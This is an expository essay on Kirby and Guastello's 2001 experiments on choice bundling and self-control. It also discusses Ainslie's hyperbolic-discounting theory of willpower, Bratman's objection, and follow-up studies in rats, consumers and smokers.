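# Kirby and Guastello's Experiment on Choice Bundling and Self-Control

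## Ainslie's theory of willpower and the prediction it makes

A person who receives an annual bonus can spend it on a holiday or use it to pay off a credit card. The holiday is the smaller-sooner reward (SS), and freedom from the debt is the larger-later one (LL). Many people intend to pay off the debt but book the holiday instead. In 2001 the psychologists Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello tested whether people become more willing to wait when they see such a choice as the first of a series. They offered students five similar choices, involving money in one experiment and pizza in another. Some students made a single choice that determined all five outcomes (imposed linking). The others made each choice separately. Some of them were told that their first choice was the best indication of their later ones (suggested linking), and the rest were not (free linking).

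Kirby and Guastello tested an idea from George Ainslie, an American psychiatrist who has worked on it since the 1970s. He calls his theory picoeconomics because it treats a person as a very small economy, a succession of motivational states that bargain with one another. The theory makes two separate claims. The first is that people are more willing to wait for a larger reward when a single choice commits them to a whole series of choices. The second is that they are also more willing to wait when they only see today's choice as a sign of how they will choose later. The first claim follows from the arithmetic of how people value delayed rewards, but the second depends on much more than that arithmetic.

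### How value falls with delay

People usually value a reward less the longer they have to wait for it. Psychologists call this delay discounting, and Ainslie's argument depends on exactly how value falls as the delay grows.

Economists normally assume exponential discounting, in which each extra day of waiting reduces a reward's remaining value by the same proportion. The formula is V = A × δ^D, where V is the present value, A the amount, D the delay and δ a number below 1. Paul Samuelson introduced the model in 1937, but he did not propose it as an empirical hypothesis, as Schuhr notes in the economics doctoral thesis *Regulation of Choice Behavior*. The model is attractive because it implies that preferences stay consistent over time. If an exponential discounter prefers $1,000 in two years to $500 in one, she will still prefer the $1,000 when the first year is up.

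Hyperbolic discounting has a different shape, steep at short delays and shallow at long ones. The usual formula is V = A/(1 + kD), where k is a personal rate of discounting. A worked example in Stein and Madden's *Choice bundling, unpacked* (2021) uses k = 0.003 per day. At that rate, $1,000 a year away is worth 1,000/(1 + 0.003 × 365), or $477.33, so the person prefers $500 now. If both rewards are delayed by another year, the $500 is worth $238.66 and the $1,000 is worth $313.48, so the same person, with the same k, prefers LL. This switch from LL to SS as the rewards get closer is a preference reversal, and with these numbers it happens about 32 days before the $500 is due.

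A third formula, quasi-hyperbolic discounting, falls between the two. The economist David Laibson popularised it in the 1990s. It keeps the exponential curve but applies one extra discount factor, β, to every delayed reward. An immediate reward is worth A and a delayed one is worth β × δ^D × A. This too produces preference reversals, because β stops reducing the value of SS when SS becomes immediately available.

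Ainslie (2015) traces his hyperbola to a 1961 experiment by Richard Herrnstein, in which pigeons pecked at two keys that delivered grain at unpredictable intervals. The pigeons divided their pecks in proportion to how often each key delivered grain, which became known as the matching law. The proportions also followed the size of the rewards, and in 1967 Shin-Ho Chung and Herrnstein found that they varied inversely with delay. Ainslie reasoned that if the same held for a single choice, the value of a reward should be inversely proportional to its delay. He set this out in 1975 in *Specious Reward*. His first formula divided by the delay, which makes the value of an immediate reward infinite. The psychologist James Mazur's version avoids this by dividing by 1 + kD.

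By then Ainslie also had evidence that animals act in advance to prevent their own preference reversals. In his 1974 experiment, some pigeons that regularly took a small immediate portion of food over a larger delayed one also pecked a key beforehand when its only effect was to remove the small portion from the coming choice. Ainslie and Monterosso, in *Will as Intertemporal Bargaining*, compare this to a person who buys only healthy food at the supermarket. But such methods remove the temptation or make it less attractive, so they don't explain how someone resists a temptation that is still available, which is what most people mean by willpower.

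### Adding up a series

Ainslie's explanation starts from the fact that the hyperbolic curve flattens at long delays. Suppose the person with k = 0.003 faces the choice between $500 and $1,000 once a year for three years, and makes one decision for all three. In each pair, LL arrives a year after SS. The table shows today's value of each reward under each of the three formulas. The exponential discounter has a yearly factor of 0.47733, chosen so that she values $1,000 in a year the same as the hyperbolic discounter does. The quasi-hyperbolic discounter has β = 0.6 and a yearly factor of 0.8.

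| | Hyperbolic SS | Hyperbolic LL | Exponential SS | Exponential LL | Quasi-hyperbolic SS | Quasi-hyperbolic LL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | $500.00 | $477.33 | $500.00 | $477.33 | $500.00 | $480.00 |
| Second pair | $238.66 | $313.48 | $238.67 | $227.84 | $240.00 | $384.00 |
| Third pair | $156.74 | $233.37 | $113.92 | $108.76 | $192.00 | $307.20 |
| Total | $895.40 | $1,024.18 | $852.59 | $813.93 | $932.00 | $1,171.20 |

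All three people choose SS when deciding on the first pair alone. The hyperbolic discounter switches to LL when making one choice for the whole series. She loses $22.67 of present value on the first pair but gains $74.82 on the second and $76.63 on the third. Her k and the amounts are the same in both cases. She already preferred LL in the two distant pairs, and bundling makes those preferences count in the decision about the near one.

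The exponential discounter has no such preferences. In her columns, LL is worth about 95 per cent of SS in every pair, so adding pairs raises both totals but never changes which is larger.

The quasi-hyperbolic discounter also switches, and by a wider margin than the hyperbolic one. So if people do wait more when one choice commits them to a series, that counts against exponential discounting but does not show that discounting is hyperbolic. Any discount curve that makes a person prefer LL when both rewards are distant and SS when they are close can give the same result, provided the gains from choosing LL in the distant pairs outweigh the loss from choosing it in the near one.

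Ainslie (2012) accepts in *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict “Eyes Open” Self-Control* that quasi-hyperbolic values can add up in favour of LL, but only for someone who "already has somehow achieved low rates of discounting". For anyone else, he argues, the effect is so weak that the formula might as well predict the opposite. He gives the example of rewards of 10 units, spaced 10 time units apart, and a discounter so impatient that the first is worth only 1 at the time of choice. On an exponential curve, with or without the extra markdown for delay, four such rewards are worth 1.111 in total, and ten are worth barely more. On a hyperbolic curve, four are worth 2.15 and ten are worth 3.08, and the total keeps growing as more are added. People are born impatient, he says, and have to learn to value the future as a banker would, so a formula that works only for those who have already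 learned this cannot explain how they learned it.

That is a fair point about where patience comes from, but it applies less to an adult in a laboratory, who may already have a moderate long-run rate, however she acquired it. For her, the quasi-hyperbolic formula does predict a bundling effect. The result depends heavily on the numbers chosen. Schuhr compares the three models on ten pairs of $100 now against $103 thirty days later, and only the hyperbolic discounter switches to the larger, later rewards when the pairs are bundled, by a margin of $1.58 on totals of about $845. But his quasi-hyperbolic discounter has a long-run rate of 50 per cent a year, at which a 3 per cent premium for a month's wait is too small even when both payments are far off. She prefers the $100 in every pair, so bundling can't change her choice.

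Ainslie also objects to how many economists came to interpret β, as a surge of appetite that comes with an imminent reward. He thinks this fits some lapses but not others, and that it leaves unclear when the delay starts, since appetite can arise well before the reward is available. He may be right, but the sums in the table don't depend on what causes the markdown.

All of these totals assume that the value of a series is the sum of the values of its members, each discounted separately from the moment of choice. Stein and Madden write this as V = Σ A/(1 + kD), with a single k throughout. The shape of the discount curve doesn't guarantee that values add this way. Someone might judge a series of payments by its total amount or by how soon the first one arrives, and then the table would predict her choices poorly. Ainslie and Monterosso cite experiments by Mazur as evidence that discounted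 values do simply add, and later studies tested the assumption in people.

### When every choice is free

So far something outside the person has tied the three choices together. In ordinary life nothing does. The person with the bonus can take the holiday this year and resolve to pay off the card with every bonus after that, and by her own present valuation this is better than any other plan. These are the four simplest plans for the three-year example, valued today by the hyperbolic discounter:

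| Plan | Present value |
|---|---|
| SS now, LL in both later years | $1,046.85 |
| LL in all three years | $1,024.18 |
| SS in all three years | $895.40 |
| LL now, SS in both later years | $872.73 |

The flaw in the top plan is that a year from now she will again face $500 at once against $1,000 in twelve months, with the same curve, and will have the same reason to choose SS "just this once". If she does so every time, she ends up with the third plan while always intending the top one. Ainslie calls this the hitch in the strategy of choosing by category, and notes that the economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin expected this behaviour when they modelled procrastination. Asking "if not now, when?" is not much help, because she can always answer "next week, when conditions will be different".

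The person needs a reason to think that the later choices depend on this one. Ainslie finds it in self-prediction. People know that their preferences are unstable, and they have no special way of knowing what they will want next year. Ainslie and Monterosso argue that a person's best guide to how she will respond to a future temptation is how she responds to a similar one now. If she takes the holiday this year, she has to expect to take it next year too. She can then no longer believe in the top plan, so she is left comparing the second plan with the third, where LL is ahead by $128.78.

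The link can be far from certain and still lead her to choose LL. In the example, choosing LL today costs her $22.67, and choosing LL rather than SS in the two later years is worth $151.45 to her now. If taking LL today raises her estimate of the chance that she will also wait in those years by more than about 15 percentage points, the expected gain exceeds the cost. If the link is weaker, she takes SS, which may be why a resolution feels stronger after a person has kept it a few times.

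Ainslie compares this situation to a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the ordinary game, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. The table has this structure if waiting counts as cooperation and the players are today's self and her successors. Whatever the later selves choose, SS today is worth $22.67 more to today's self than LL, but a series in which every self chooses SS is worth much less to her than one in which every self chooses LL. Two people who play repeatedly can sustain cooperation because each fears the other's retaliation. A later self cannot punish an earlier one, so Ainslie modifies the game. In his version, a lapse destroys the later self's confidence in her successors. She sees that the earlier self gave in, expects her successors to do the same, and concludes that waiting on her own would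 be wasted. A recovering alcoholic refuses a drink, in Ainslie's words, because it "would impair the current credibility of her future sobriety", and without that credibility she has little reason to stay sober tonight.

Ainslie uses "personal rule" to mean a settled pattern of cooperation among these successive selves, and he thinks willpower is nothing more than this. It requires no separate faculty that overrules a person's motives. It does require a clear idea of which choices belong to the series, which implies that resolutions with clear limits are more likely to last. Someone who has stopped drinking may tell herself that New Year's Eve is an exception, but she could say the same of her birthday or any Saturday. She can at least draw a clear line between some drinking and none, whereas a dieter has to eat something and has no such line to defend. Ainslie connects this with different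 rates of success. He reports that most smokers and about half of alcoholics eventually quit for good, while only about 5 per cent of overweight dieters keep the weight off. The figures fit his account, but the three groups differ in many other ways, and a person can hardly give up an appetite for food.

Direct evidence for self-prediction is hard to get. Ainslie and Monterosso doubt that controlled experiments can study it at all, because a person's forecast of her own behaviour changes that behaviour. They rely instead on a thought experiment about a smoker who is trying to quit and craves a cigarette. An angel tells her that she will smoke a pack a day from tomorrow, whatever she does now. Refusing this cigarette then seems pointless. If the angel says instead that she will never smoke again after today, the cigarette seems harmless. Refusing it appears worth the effort only if her future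 smoking is still undecided. One cigarette does almost nothing physically to cause later ones, so Ainslie and Monterosso conclude that it matters as a precedent.

### Bratman's objection

The philosopher Michael Bratman objects that the evidence a choice gives about later choices is no reason to change it. Even if a person who refuses the cigarette tonight is more likely to refuse tomorrow's, both refusals may come from the same steady character. In that case, tonight's refusal is a sign of her character and does not cause tomorrow's. Refusing the cigarette to have that good evidence would be like avoiding the doctor in order not to be ill.

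The dispute has the same form as Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory. A player can take a closed box alone or take it together with an open box containing $1,000. A highly reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that she would take only that box, and has left it empty if it predicted that she would take both. Taking both always gets her $1,000 more than taking only the closed box would, but taking only the closed box is very good evidence that it contains $1 million. People who favor taking both argue that a choice should be judged by what it causes, and Bratman's objection applies that standard to the smoker. Ainslie counts Newcomb's problem among the cases that support his theory.

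His texts contain a better answer, which is that a lapse also has effects. The smoker will remember tonight. If she gives in, tomorrow she will have less confidence in the rule, so she will expect less from keeping it and be more likely to give in again. Tonight's choice therefore causally affects tomorrow's by changing what she believes. On this reading, the angel story does not quite show what Ainslie and Monterosso take from it. When the angel fixes the future, she removes both the influence of tonight's choice and its value as evidence, so the story cannot show which of the two had kept the smoker from giving in.

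The answer is good but incomplete. It makes the present self's reason depend on how later selves will react, and they need their own reason to react that way. In an open-ended series, each of them has one, because there is always a further self whose confidence is at stake. In a series with a known last choice, the final self has nobody left to influence and so has no reason of this kind to wait. The self before her can foresee that, so she has no such reason either, and the same reasoning applies back to the first choice. Ainslie's examples, such as sobriety and saving, have no fixed end, and for them the answer looks sound to me only if some later self will still care about the precedent.

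In *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower*, Bratman (2005) gives his own account of how it can be rational to keep a rule under temptation. He considers someone who values productive evenings and so has a policy of drinking only one glass of wine at dinner, but who, in the middle of dinner, prefers a second glass to stopping, just this once. Keeping to the policy is puzzling because it is normally rational to act on one's present preference. Bratman offers two grounds for keeping to it. First, a policy organises a person's thought and action over time, so it has a better claim than a passing preference to represent where she stands. Second, if she knows that she would later regret the second glass and be glad to have stopped at one, that knowledge can deprive the passing preference of its usual authority. Neither ground requires her to treat tonight's choice as a prediction of what she will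 choose tomorrow.

Ainslie criticises Bratman's earlier work for treating resolve as a matter of not reopening the question. People often do reopen it, he says, and still refuse the temptation after considering it directly. This is a strong objection to a theory that relies only on not reconsidering, but the 2005 essay addresses the diner who does reconsider, and its appeal to regret is meant for her. The two still differ because Bratman asks when it makes sense to keep a rule, while Ainslie asks what moves people to keep one. Ainslie's answer requires only that people respond to a precedent, wisely or not. An experimenter can try to test whether they do by telling them that today's choice is a sign of their later ones, while leaving every choice free.

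## The two experiments of 2001

Kris Kirby taught psychology at Williams College in Massachusetts, and Barbarose Guastello had been one of his students. On his faculty page, Kirby marks her as an undergraduate co-author of the 2001 paper and lists her 1997 honours thesis, *Motivating self-control by linking future rewards*. Kirby earned his doctorate at Harvard and had published with Herrnstein, whose pigeon experiments were the basis for Ainslie's hyperbolic discount curve. In a 1995 experiment that Ainslie and Monterosso cite, Kirby and Herrnstein found that more than 90 per cent of participants switched from a smaller-sooner cash award to a larger-later one as the delay to both awards grew.

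Psychologists already knew that people reverse their preferences over money, but they had not tested whether people wait longer when they see a choice as one of a series. In *Do People Bundle Sequences of Choices?*, Ainslie, Harrison and colleagues (2018) counted only two earlier experiments on that question in people, and Kirby and Guastello's was the first.

### The procedure

The paper's abstract reports 60 students in Experiment 1, which used money, and 34 in Experiment 2, which used food. A systematic review by Scholten, Scheres and colleagues (2019), *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting*, reports 72 and 38, most of them women. The abstract's figures may leave out students who never reached the series of five choices. The review lists delays of 1 to 46 days for money and 7 days for food. It classes the rewards as potentially real, meaning that students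 knew they would receive the outcome of one choice, selected at the end.

Kirby and Guastello measured how much a delayed reward was worth to each student with a method that Becker, DeGroot and Marschak had published in 1964. For example, a student who can have $10 in a week names the smallest sum she would accept today instead, and the experimenter draws a price at random. If the price is at least as high as her sum, she gets the price today, and if it is lower, she waits for the $10. Her best strategy is to answer truthfully, because any other answer can leave her worse off. Suppose the $10 is worth $8 to her now. If she says $9 and the price is $8.50, she has to wait for something worth $8 to her when she could have had $8.50 today. If she says $7 and the price is $7.50, she gets 50 cents less than the delayed reward was worth to her.

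However, Ainslie and colleagues point out that the incentive to answer precisely is weak. If every price between $0 and $10 is equally likely, an answer that is a dollar off costs the student 5 cents on average. They add that untrained people often misunderstand the method.

Kirby and Guastello then needed, for each student, a pair of rewards from which she chose SS, because the experiment could not detect an increase in patience in someone who already preferred LL. They kept the delayed reward fixed and varied the immediate one, according to Scholten and colleagues. Once a student had chosen SS, Kirby and Guastello offered her the same pair again as the first of five. The wait between SS and LL was the same in all five pairs, and Ainslie and Monterosso report that the choices were a week apart.

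Kirby and Guastello randomly assigned the students to three conditions. Under imposed linking, a student had to choose either SS or LL for all five pairs. Under free linking, a student chose only for the first pair, and the experimenters said they would contact her on the later dates for her other choices. They never did, which economists later criticised. Students under suggested linking got the same instructions as those under free linking, but the experimenters also told them that their present choice "is the best indication of how you will choose every time".

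### What the students chose

Most students under imposed linking chose the five larger, later rewards, although each of them had chosen the smaller, sooner reward when offered only the first pair. In the money experiment, a third of the students who could choose independently each week also switched to the larger, later reward. If the three groups were equal in size, that is about 13 of 40 students.

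Later accounts disagree about the effect of suggested linking. Stein and Madden write that it had a significant effect for food but that the effect for money fell short of significance. Scholten and colleagues write in their discussion that discounting decreased under suggested linking, without distinguishing money from food, but their table of results shows a decrease only for food. The table is consistent with Stein and Madden's account, so the unqualified statement in the discussion looks like a loose summary of several experiments. Ainslie and Monterosso also don't distinguish money from food when they say that the suggestion increased preference for LL, though less than direct bundling did. The best reading is that suggested linking worked for food, though less strongly than imposed linking, and that the money experiment did not establish an effect.

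The money result is still poor evidence that the suggestion did nothing. With 20 students in each group and 13 switchers in all, 4 could have switched under free linking and 9 under suggested linking. Even that difference would not have been significant at the usual 5 per cent level on a two-sided Fisher's exact test (p = 0.18). If the groups in the food experiment were equal, each had only 11 or 12 students. With 11 in each, if 3 switched in one group, 9 would have to switch in the other for the difference to be significant on the same test. A more lenient test would require a smaller difference, but any effect that reached significance in groups that small must have been large in the sample, and it probably overstates the effect in students generally.

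### What each condition tests

Under imposed linking, a student makes a single choice that determines all five rewards, so she has no later choices to predict. The condition tests whether people add up discounted values as Ainslie's arithmetic requires. That arithmetic implies that only some students should switch. For example, a hyperbolic discounter might face five pairs a week apart, each with an LL of $10 that arrives a week after SS. The table shows the SS amount that she would value as much as LL, first for a single pair and then for all five together.

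| Daily rate k | SS equal to LL, one pair | SS equal to LL, five pairs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | $8.77 | $8.97 | $0.20 |
| 0.05 | $7.41 | $8.03 | $0.62 |
| 0.10 | $5.88 | $7.00 | $1.12 |

At k = 0.05, a person takes $7.70 today over $10 next week, but she prefers five payments of $10 to five payments of $7.70. If the smaller, sooner reward (SS) is $8.50, she takes it whether the choice is single or linked. Imposed linking should therefore reverse only mild preferences for SS. If the theory is right, the students who switched must have been fairly close to indifference between the two rewards. The range of SS amounts at which linking reverses the choice is also wider for people who discount steeply, so if the students were more impatient for pizza than for money, an effect was more likely to appear in the food experiment.

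A positive result under imposed linking supports the idea that people add up the values of rewards, or that something mimics this, such as greater patience with larger totals. It provides little evidence about willpower, because participants decide once and need no resolve to maintain the decision. Ainslie and colleagues don't count the effect of a forced link as choice bundling, a term they reserve for cases in which people are free to vary their choices over the sequence. Stein and Madden similarly distinguish bundling the consequences of a choice, which an experimenter can do by paying out rewards in series, from bundling choices themselves into a lasting pattern of behaviour.

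Suggested linking leaves the student free to choose each week, so the later rewards can affect her decision only if she thinks today's choice is evidence of what she will choose later. For the same discounter with k = 0.05 and an SS of $7.70, choosing LL today costs 29 cents of present value, while choosing LL rather than SS in the other four weeks is worth $1.37 to her now. She should wait if doing so raises her estimate of the chance that she will also wait in those weeks by more than about 21 percentage points. If SS is $7.95, the cost is 54 cents and the later gain is 81 cents, so she needs an increase of about 67 points. An uncertain link should therefore change the choices of only those students who are nearly indifferent. The weaker effect of suggested linking on food fits that prediction, but the same pattern would have appeared if many students had ignored the suggestion.

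Nobody knew whether the experimenters' sentence was true. Ainslie and Monterosso argue that believing such a sentence tends to make it true, because the more explicitly a person regards today's choice as a test case, the better it predicts her later ones. The sentence describes the choice only as an indication of later choices, not as a cause, so it comes close to the kind of reason that Bratman rejects. The series has a known end, so a student who reasons backwards from the fifth week has no reason to set a good precedent in the first. If the suggestion did make students wait, they either did not reason backwards or responded to their choice as a sign of what they would do later. The experiment can't separate these possibilities or rule out that students took the sentence as a hint about what the experimenters wanted.

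Students in the free-linking condition also knew that four similar choices lay ahead. If Ainslie is right, some of them should have seen without prompting that today's choice was a precedent. The condition is used both to test whether people link their choices spontaneously and as the control for suggested linking. These uses conflict, because if many students in the control group were already linking their choices, comparing the two groups understates how much self-prediction matters.

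### The missing baseline

All the students entered the series just after choosing SS, and people do not always make the same choice when they face the same pair twice. If a student chooses at random, taking SS two times out of three, she has a one-in-three chance of taking LL the next time she faces the pair, even if she has just taken SS. A group of such students would reproduce the one third who switched to LL in the money experiment without considering the later choices. Random switches from LL to SS could not have offset these, because nobody entered the series after choosing LL.

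Searching for a pair on which each student takes SS can make the problem worse. Suppose an experimenter raises the SS amount in five steps, stopping the first time the student takes it, and the student's chances of taking it at each step are 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent. The search will often stop early, on a choice that she would not usually make. If she faces the same pair again, still on its own, she will take LL about 52 per cent of the time.

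Those percentages are invented, and Kirby and Guastello's search may have produced less wavering. A student with a firm preference for SS would rarely switch by chance. But the theory predicts a reversal only for students who are fairly close to indifference, who are also the most likely to waver. If an experimenter chose pairs with a much more attractive SS, first choices would be steadier, but linking would also be less likely to change them.

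The direct way to measure wavering is to offer some students the same pair again as a single choice, with no series in view. Ainslie and colleagues describe three conditions, all of which present a series, and Scholten and colleagues list free linking as the control. The 2001 design therefore had no group for measuring how often students switched simply because they were choosing again.

Without that baseline, a student's switch from her own earlier choice is weak evidence that linking changed her mind. Comparisons between the three groups are stronger evidence, because random assignment should have spread the students who waver about evenly among them. Discounting fell more under imposed linking than under free linking in both experiments, and wavering alone does not explain that difference. The same reasoning supports the food result for suggested linking, although the groups were small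 and the instructions may have contained a hint.

The one-third figure from the money experiment is much harder to interpret. The share of students who switched to waiting because they could see similar choices ahead could be anywhere from zero to the full third. The figure also includes students under suggested linking, so it does not isolate what people do without prompting. Kirby and Guastello called their paper *Making Choices in Anticipation of Similar Future Choices Can Increase Self-Control*, but students under imposed linking had no future choices to anticipate, so the main support for the title comes from the smaller food experiment. If the money experiment had included a fourth group of about 20 students who were offered the same pair again on its own, it would have given a first estimate of how many students in the other groups switched only because they wavered.

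## Tests in rats, consumers and smokers, 2003 to 2011

Rats are useful for checking the imposed-linking result of 2001 because they can't guess what an experimenter hopes to see and will face the same pair of rewards day after day. In *Building blocks of self-control*, Ainslie and Monterosso (2003) gave eight rats a choice between two levers. One delivered sucrose solution at once, in an amount that varied between sessions from 25 to 150 microlitres. The other delivered 150 microlitres after three seconds.

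In the single condition, each press produced one delivery, and the levers returned six seconds after the press. In the bundled condition, each press produced three deliveries of the same kind, six seconds apart, before the levers returned. The rats could therefore drink at about the same rate in both conditions. The only difference was that each press in the bundled condition also determined the next two deliveries.

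The rats chose LL more often when the rewards came in bundles, and the difference was clear when the immediate amount was 50, 75 or 100 microlitres. At the other amounts, the rats strongly preferred one lever whether or not the rewards were bundled. Ainslie's arithmetic implies a shift in about that range. If a rat values 75 microlitres now as much as 150 in three seconds, its k is one third per second. Adding up three deliveries on each side then raises the immediate amount that equals LL from 75 to about 90 microlitres. The match is only weak support for the arithmetic, because almost any influence on choice shows up most clearly where an animal is close to indifferent.

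Ainslie and Monterosso ran 72 daily sessions in four blocks, in the order single, bundled, bundled, single. If the rats had only grown more patient with practice, they would have chosen LL more often in bundled sessions than in single ones in the first half, and less often in the second. They chose it more often in bundled sessions in both halves, though the evidence was stronger in the first (p < 0.001) than in the second (p = 0.03). Thirst is also unlikely to explain the difference, since the rats stopped after about 54 rewards from free choices in a single session and 56 in a bundled one.

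A follow-up published in 2013 divided 24 rats into groups that received one, three or nine rewards per press. The rats that received nine chose LL the most, across delays of up to 17.5 seconds. Those that received three did not differ significantly from those that received one, so the follow-up did not reproduce the 2003 effect at the original bundle size. However, it compared small groups of different rats, whereas Ainslie and Monterosso compared each rat with itself. Stein and Madden report that animals' choices roughly matched the additive formula in the two studies that had varied bundle size before theirs, but caution that the samples were small.

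When the rats in the nine-reward group went back to single rewards, they chose LL more often than they had before the bundles. Adding up rewards can't explain this, because a single choice has no later rewards to add and the formula assumes that k stays the same. The rats may have become used to waiting. Such a carry-over could also explain why the 2003 effect was weaker in the second half, when the single sessions came after 36 sessions of bundles.

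The rat experiments support the claim that an animal choosing between two series of rewards responds to the later rewards, not only the first. They also make it less likely that imposed linking worked in 2001 only because students guessed its purpose. They provide little evidence about self-prediction, because a bundled press, like imposed linking, leaves no later choice to predict. Rats in the single condition made repeated free choices, much like students under free linking, but the procedure could not show whether they treated one press as a precedent for the next.

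### Whether delayed values add up

Researchers can also test the additive formula without any conflict between SS and LL. Suppose a person values $100 in a month at $80 today, and $100 in two months at $70. If she discounts each payment separately and adds the results, she should value the two together at $150. *The present values of delayed rewards are approximately additive* (Kirby, 2006) addresses this question. According to *Discounting of reward sequences* (Zarr, Alexander and Brown, 2014), the additive model accurately predicted the choices Kirby's participants made about real money.

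The word "approximately" could matter, because the effect of bundling often depends on small differences in value. For example, the student with k = 0.05 faces five weekly choices between $7.70 now and $10 a week later. The five LL payments are worth $25.97 to her today and the five SS payments $24.90, a difference of about 4 per cent. An error of that size in one total would be enough to change the prediction. But the two series have the same length and spacing, so a departure from additivity would probably affect both totals in the same direction and largely cancel out.

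Zarr and colleagues ran a test with 25 people and hypothetical money. They looked for the immediate sum that each person valued as much as three payments of $1,000, a year or five years apart. The additive model fitted the answers better than a rival in which nearby rewards raise one another's value. An exponential curve best described the answers of about a fifth of the participants. Those people may well add up values, but bundling should not make them more patient.

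In an experiment with rats, the additive model fitted well overall, but the rats valued a pair of deliveries less than it predicted when the second came 8 or 16 seconds after the press, and more when it came within 4 seconds. If people also give distant rewards less weight than the hyperbola implies, bundling should help them less than Ainslie's sums suggest, because the gain from LL comes from the later pairs.

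### When a series makes people indulge

Kirby and Guastello claimed in their title that anticipating similar choices can increase self-control. In 2007 two business-school researchers, Khan and Dhar, reported in *Where There Is a Way, Is There a Will?* that it can reduce self-control. In their experiment closest to the 2001 design, 132 MBA students at a South Asian university filled in a survey about their habits and lifestyle. As payment, each could take 100 rupees immediately afterwards or 175 rupees two weeks later. Khan and Dhar told some students that in a month they would complete a similar survey and have the same choice. The others knew only about the present choice.

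Of the 70 students who saw a single choice, 26 (37.1 per cent) took the 100 rupees, compared with 40 of the 62 (64.5 per cent) who knew of the second choice. Chance would rarely produce a difference this large.

The survey also included a questionnaire on impulsiveness. Students who scored high on self-control accounted for the whole effect. Of these, 21.3 per cent took the immediate money when they saw a single choice, and 64.4 per cent took it when they expected another. About two-thirds of the students who scored low took it in each condition. Khan and Dhar describe this as a median split, but it put 92 students in the high group and 40 in the low one, so the exact figures should be read with some caution. Their analysis of the full range of scores is consistent with this pattern, since impulsiveness predicted choice only among students who saw a single choice.

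Khan and Dhar found the same pattern with films, magazines and snacks. The table gives the share of people who took the more tempting option in each experiment.

| Choice | People compared | Choice seen on its own | Choice seen as the first of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowbrow or highbrow film | 80 | 57.5% | 80% |
| Lowbrow or highbrow magazine | 60 | 53% | 83% |
| Large cookie or plain fat-free yogurt | 60 | 57% | 83.3% |
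| The same snacks, new participants | 80 | 47.5% | 70% |
| 100 rupees now or 175 in two weeks | 132 | 37.1% | 64.5% |
| The same snacks, a further experiment | 60 | 46.6% | 90% |

Khan and Dhar's explanation is that people expect to behave well next time, and that this expectation relieves the guilt of indulging now. In a companion experiment to the magazine study, 67 per cent of the women asked to predict next week's choice said they would pick a highbrow magazine, but only 36 per cent of a comparable group did so when the week came. In one of the snack experiments, women who expected the same choice again anticipated less guilt from eating the cookie, 3.16 on a seven-point scale against 4.60. Khan and Dhar did not measure guilt or predictions in the rupee experiment, so applying the explanation to money is an extrapolation.

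They also manipulated the expectation directly by telling women what next week's snack would be. Of those told it would be yogurt, 90 per cent took the cookie now, compared with 42.5 per cent of those told it would be a cookie. The second figure was about the same as with no future snack. This test resembles the angel story that Ainslie and Monterosso tell about the smoker, and the results support half of it. The guarantee of yogurt made taking the cookie now look harmless, but the guarantee of a cookie did not make resisting look pointless. However, one more cookie is a much milder prospect than a lifetime of smoking.

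These results are hard to reconcile with a simple reading of the 2001 paper's title, but they don't contradict its data. Every student in that experiment had chosen SS before entering the series, so if free linking made indulging more tempting, the effect could have appeared only as fewer switches to LL. Nobody could have noticed that without a baseline.

Khan and Dhar's last experiment in the table included a third group, who were given Kirby and Guastello's suggestion that today's choice was the best indicator of next week's, because they would then be in the same situation. In this group 53 per cent took the cookie, against 90 per cent of those who expected a second choice but heard no suggestion. With 30 people in each group, that is strong evidence that the suggestion changed choices. But 46.6 per cent had taken the cookie when they saw the choice on its own, so the suggestion only offset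 the harm done by expecting a second choice. If Khan and Dhar had compared only the two groups that expected a second choice, as the 2001 design did, they would have seen a large gain in self-control and had no reason to suspect that it merely reversed an earlier loss.

The magazine experiment offers some evidence on this suggestion, because the participants came back a week later and chose again. Among women who hadn't known of the second choice, the first choice was a poor guide to the second. The published percentages imply that only 4 of the 16 who first took a lowbrow magazine took one again, and 8 of the 14 who first took a highbrow one switched. Women who knew of the second choice were more consistent. Of the 25 who began with a lowbrow magazine, 15 repeated it, as did 4 of the 5 who began with a highbrow one. That fits Ainslie's view that people make a choice more predictive by seeing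 it as one of a series, although most of those who repeated their choice here indulged both times.

Which effect prevails seems to depend on whether people believe that today's choice predicts the next one. Someone who thinks she can have the cookie now and the yogurt next week is following the plan that is most attractive but least credible in Ainslie's theory, SS now and LL later. But his arithmetic alone doesn't predict that she will indulge more than she would in a single choice. If she sees no link between the choices, the later rewards are the same whatever she does today, so they don't affect how she compares today's options. Explaining the extra indulgence requires something like Khan and Dhar's guilt, where expecting to make a virtuous choice later changes the value of indulging now.

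The length of the series probably matters as well. Khan and Dhar's participants looked ahead to one further choice, and Kirby and Guastello's to four. With only two weekly pairs, the student with k = 0.05 would still prefer two payments of $7.70 to two of $10, even if one decision fixed both. In the rupee experiment, binding the two payments together would have changed choices only within a narrow range of daily k, from about 0.054 to 0.069. Yet a single future choice was enough for people to intend to choose better later. No study in this period varied both the length of the series and the strength of the link, so how much each contributes is unknown.

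### Smokers and non-smokers

Smokers make the same small choice many times a day, so smoking is a natural case for a theory about series of choices. In 2011 Hofmeyr, Ainslie and colleagues, in *The relationship between addiction and reward bundling*, reused the three linking conditions with 30 regular smokers and 30 non-smokers, all undergraduates at the University of Cape Town. The students chose between smaller-sooner and larger-later sums of money in four decisions two weeks apart, and received the sums they chose. Unlike Kirby and Guastello, the researchers followed the free and suggested groups through the whole series.

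Smokers chose the larger, later reward more often under suggested and imposed linking than under free linking, and Scholten and colleagues report that imposed linking had the larger effect. Non-smokers showed no such difference. Hofmeyr and colleagues had expected non-smokers to benefit less because, they argued, people without a propensity to addiction already tend to see such choices as part of a sequence.

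The smokers' preference for LL also grew with repeated experience. Under imposed linking the first choice settled all four, so any growth within the series must have come from smokers who could still choose. Ainslie's theory predicts this growth, because each kept resolution makes the next more credible. The growth is harder to reconcile with the explanation that students reasoned backwards from the last choice. Practice with the task is a more ordinary possible explanation, and it would also apply to smokers under free linking.

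If the groups were equal, each combination of smoking status and linking condition had only ten students. Suppose 2 of 10 chose LL on their first decision under free linking. The difference would be significant on a two-sided Fisher's exact test only if at least 8 of 10 chose it under suggested linking. Later decisions add information about the students who were free to vary them, but under imposed linking each student in effect made only one decision. Schuhr and other economists also criticized the methods of the early human studies.

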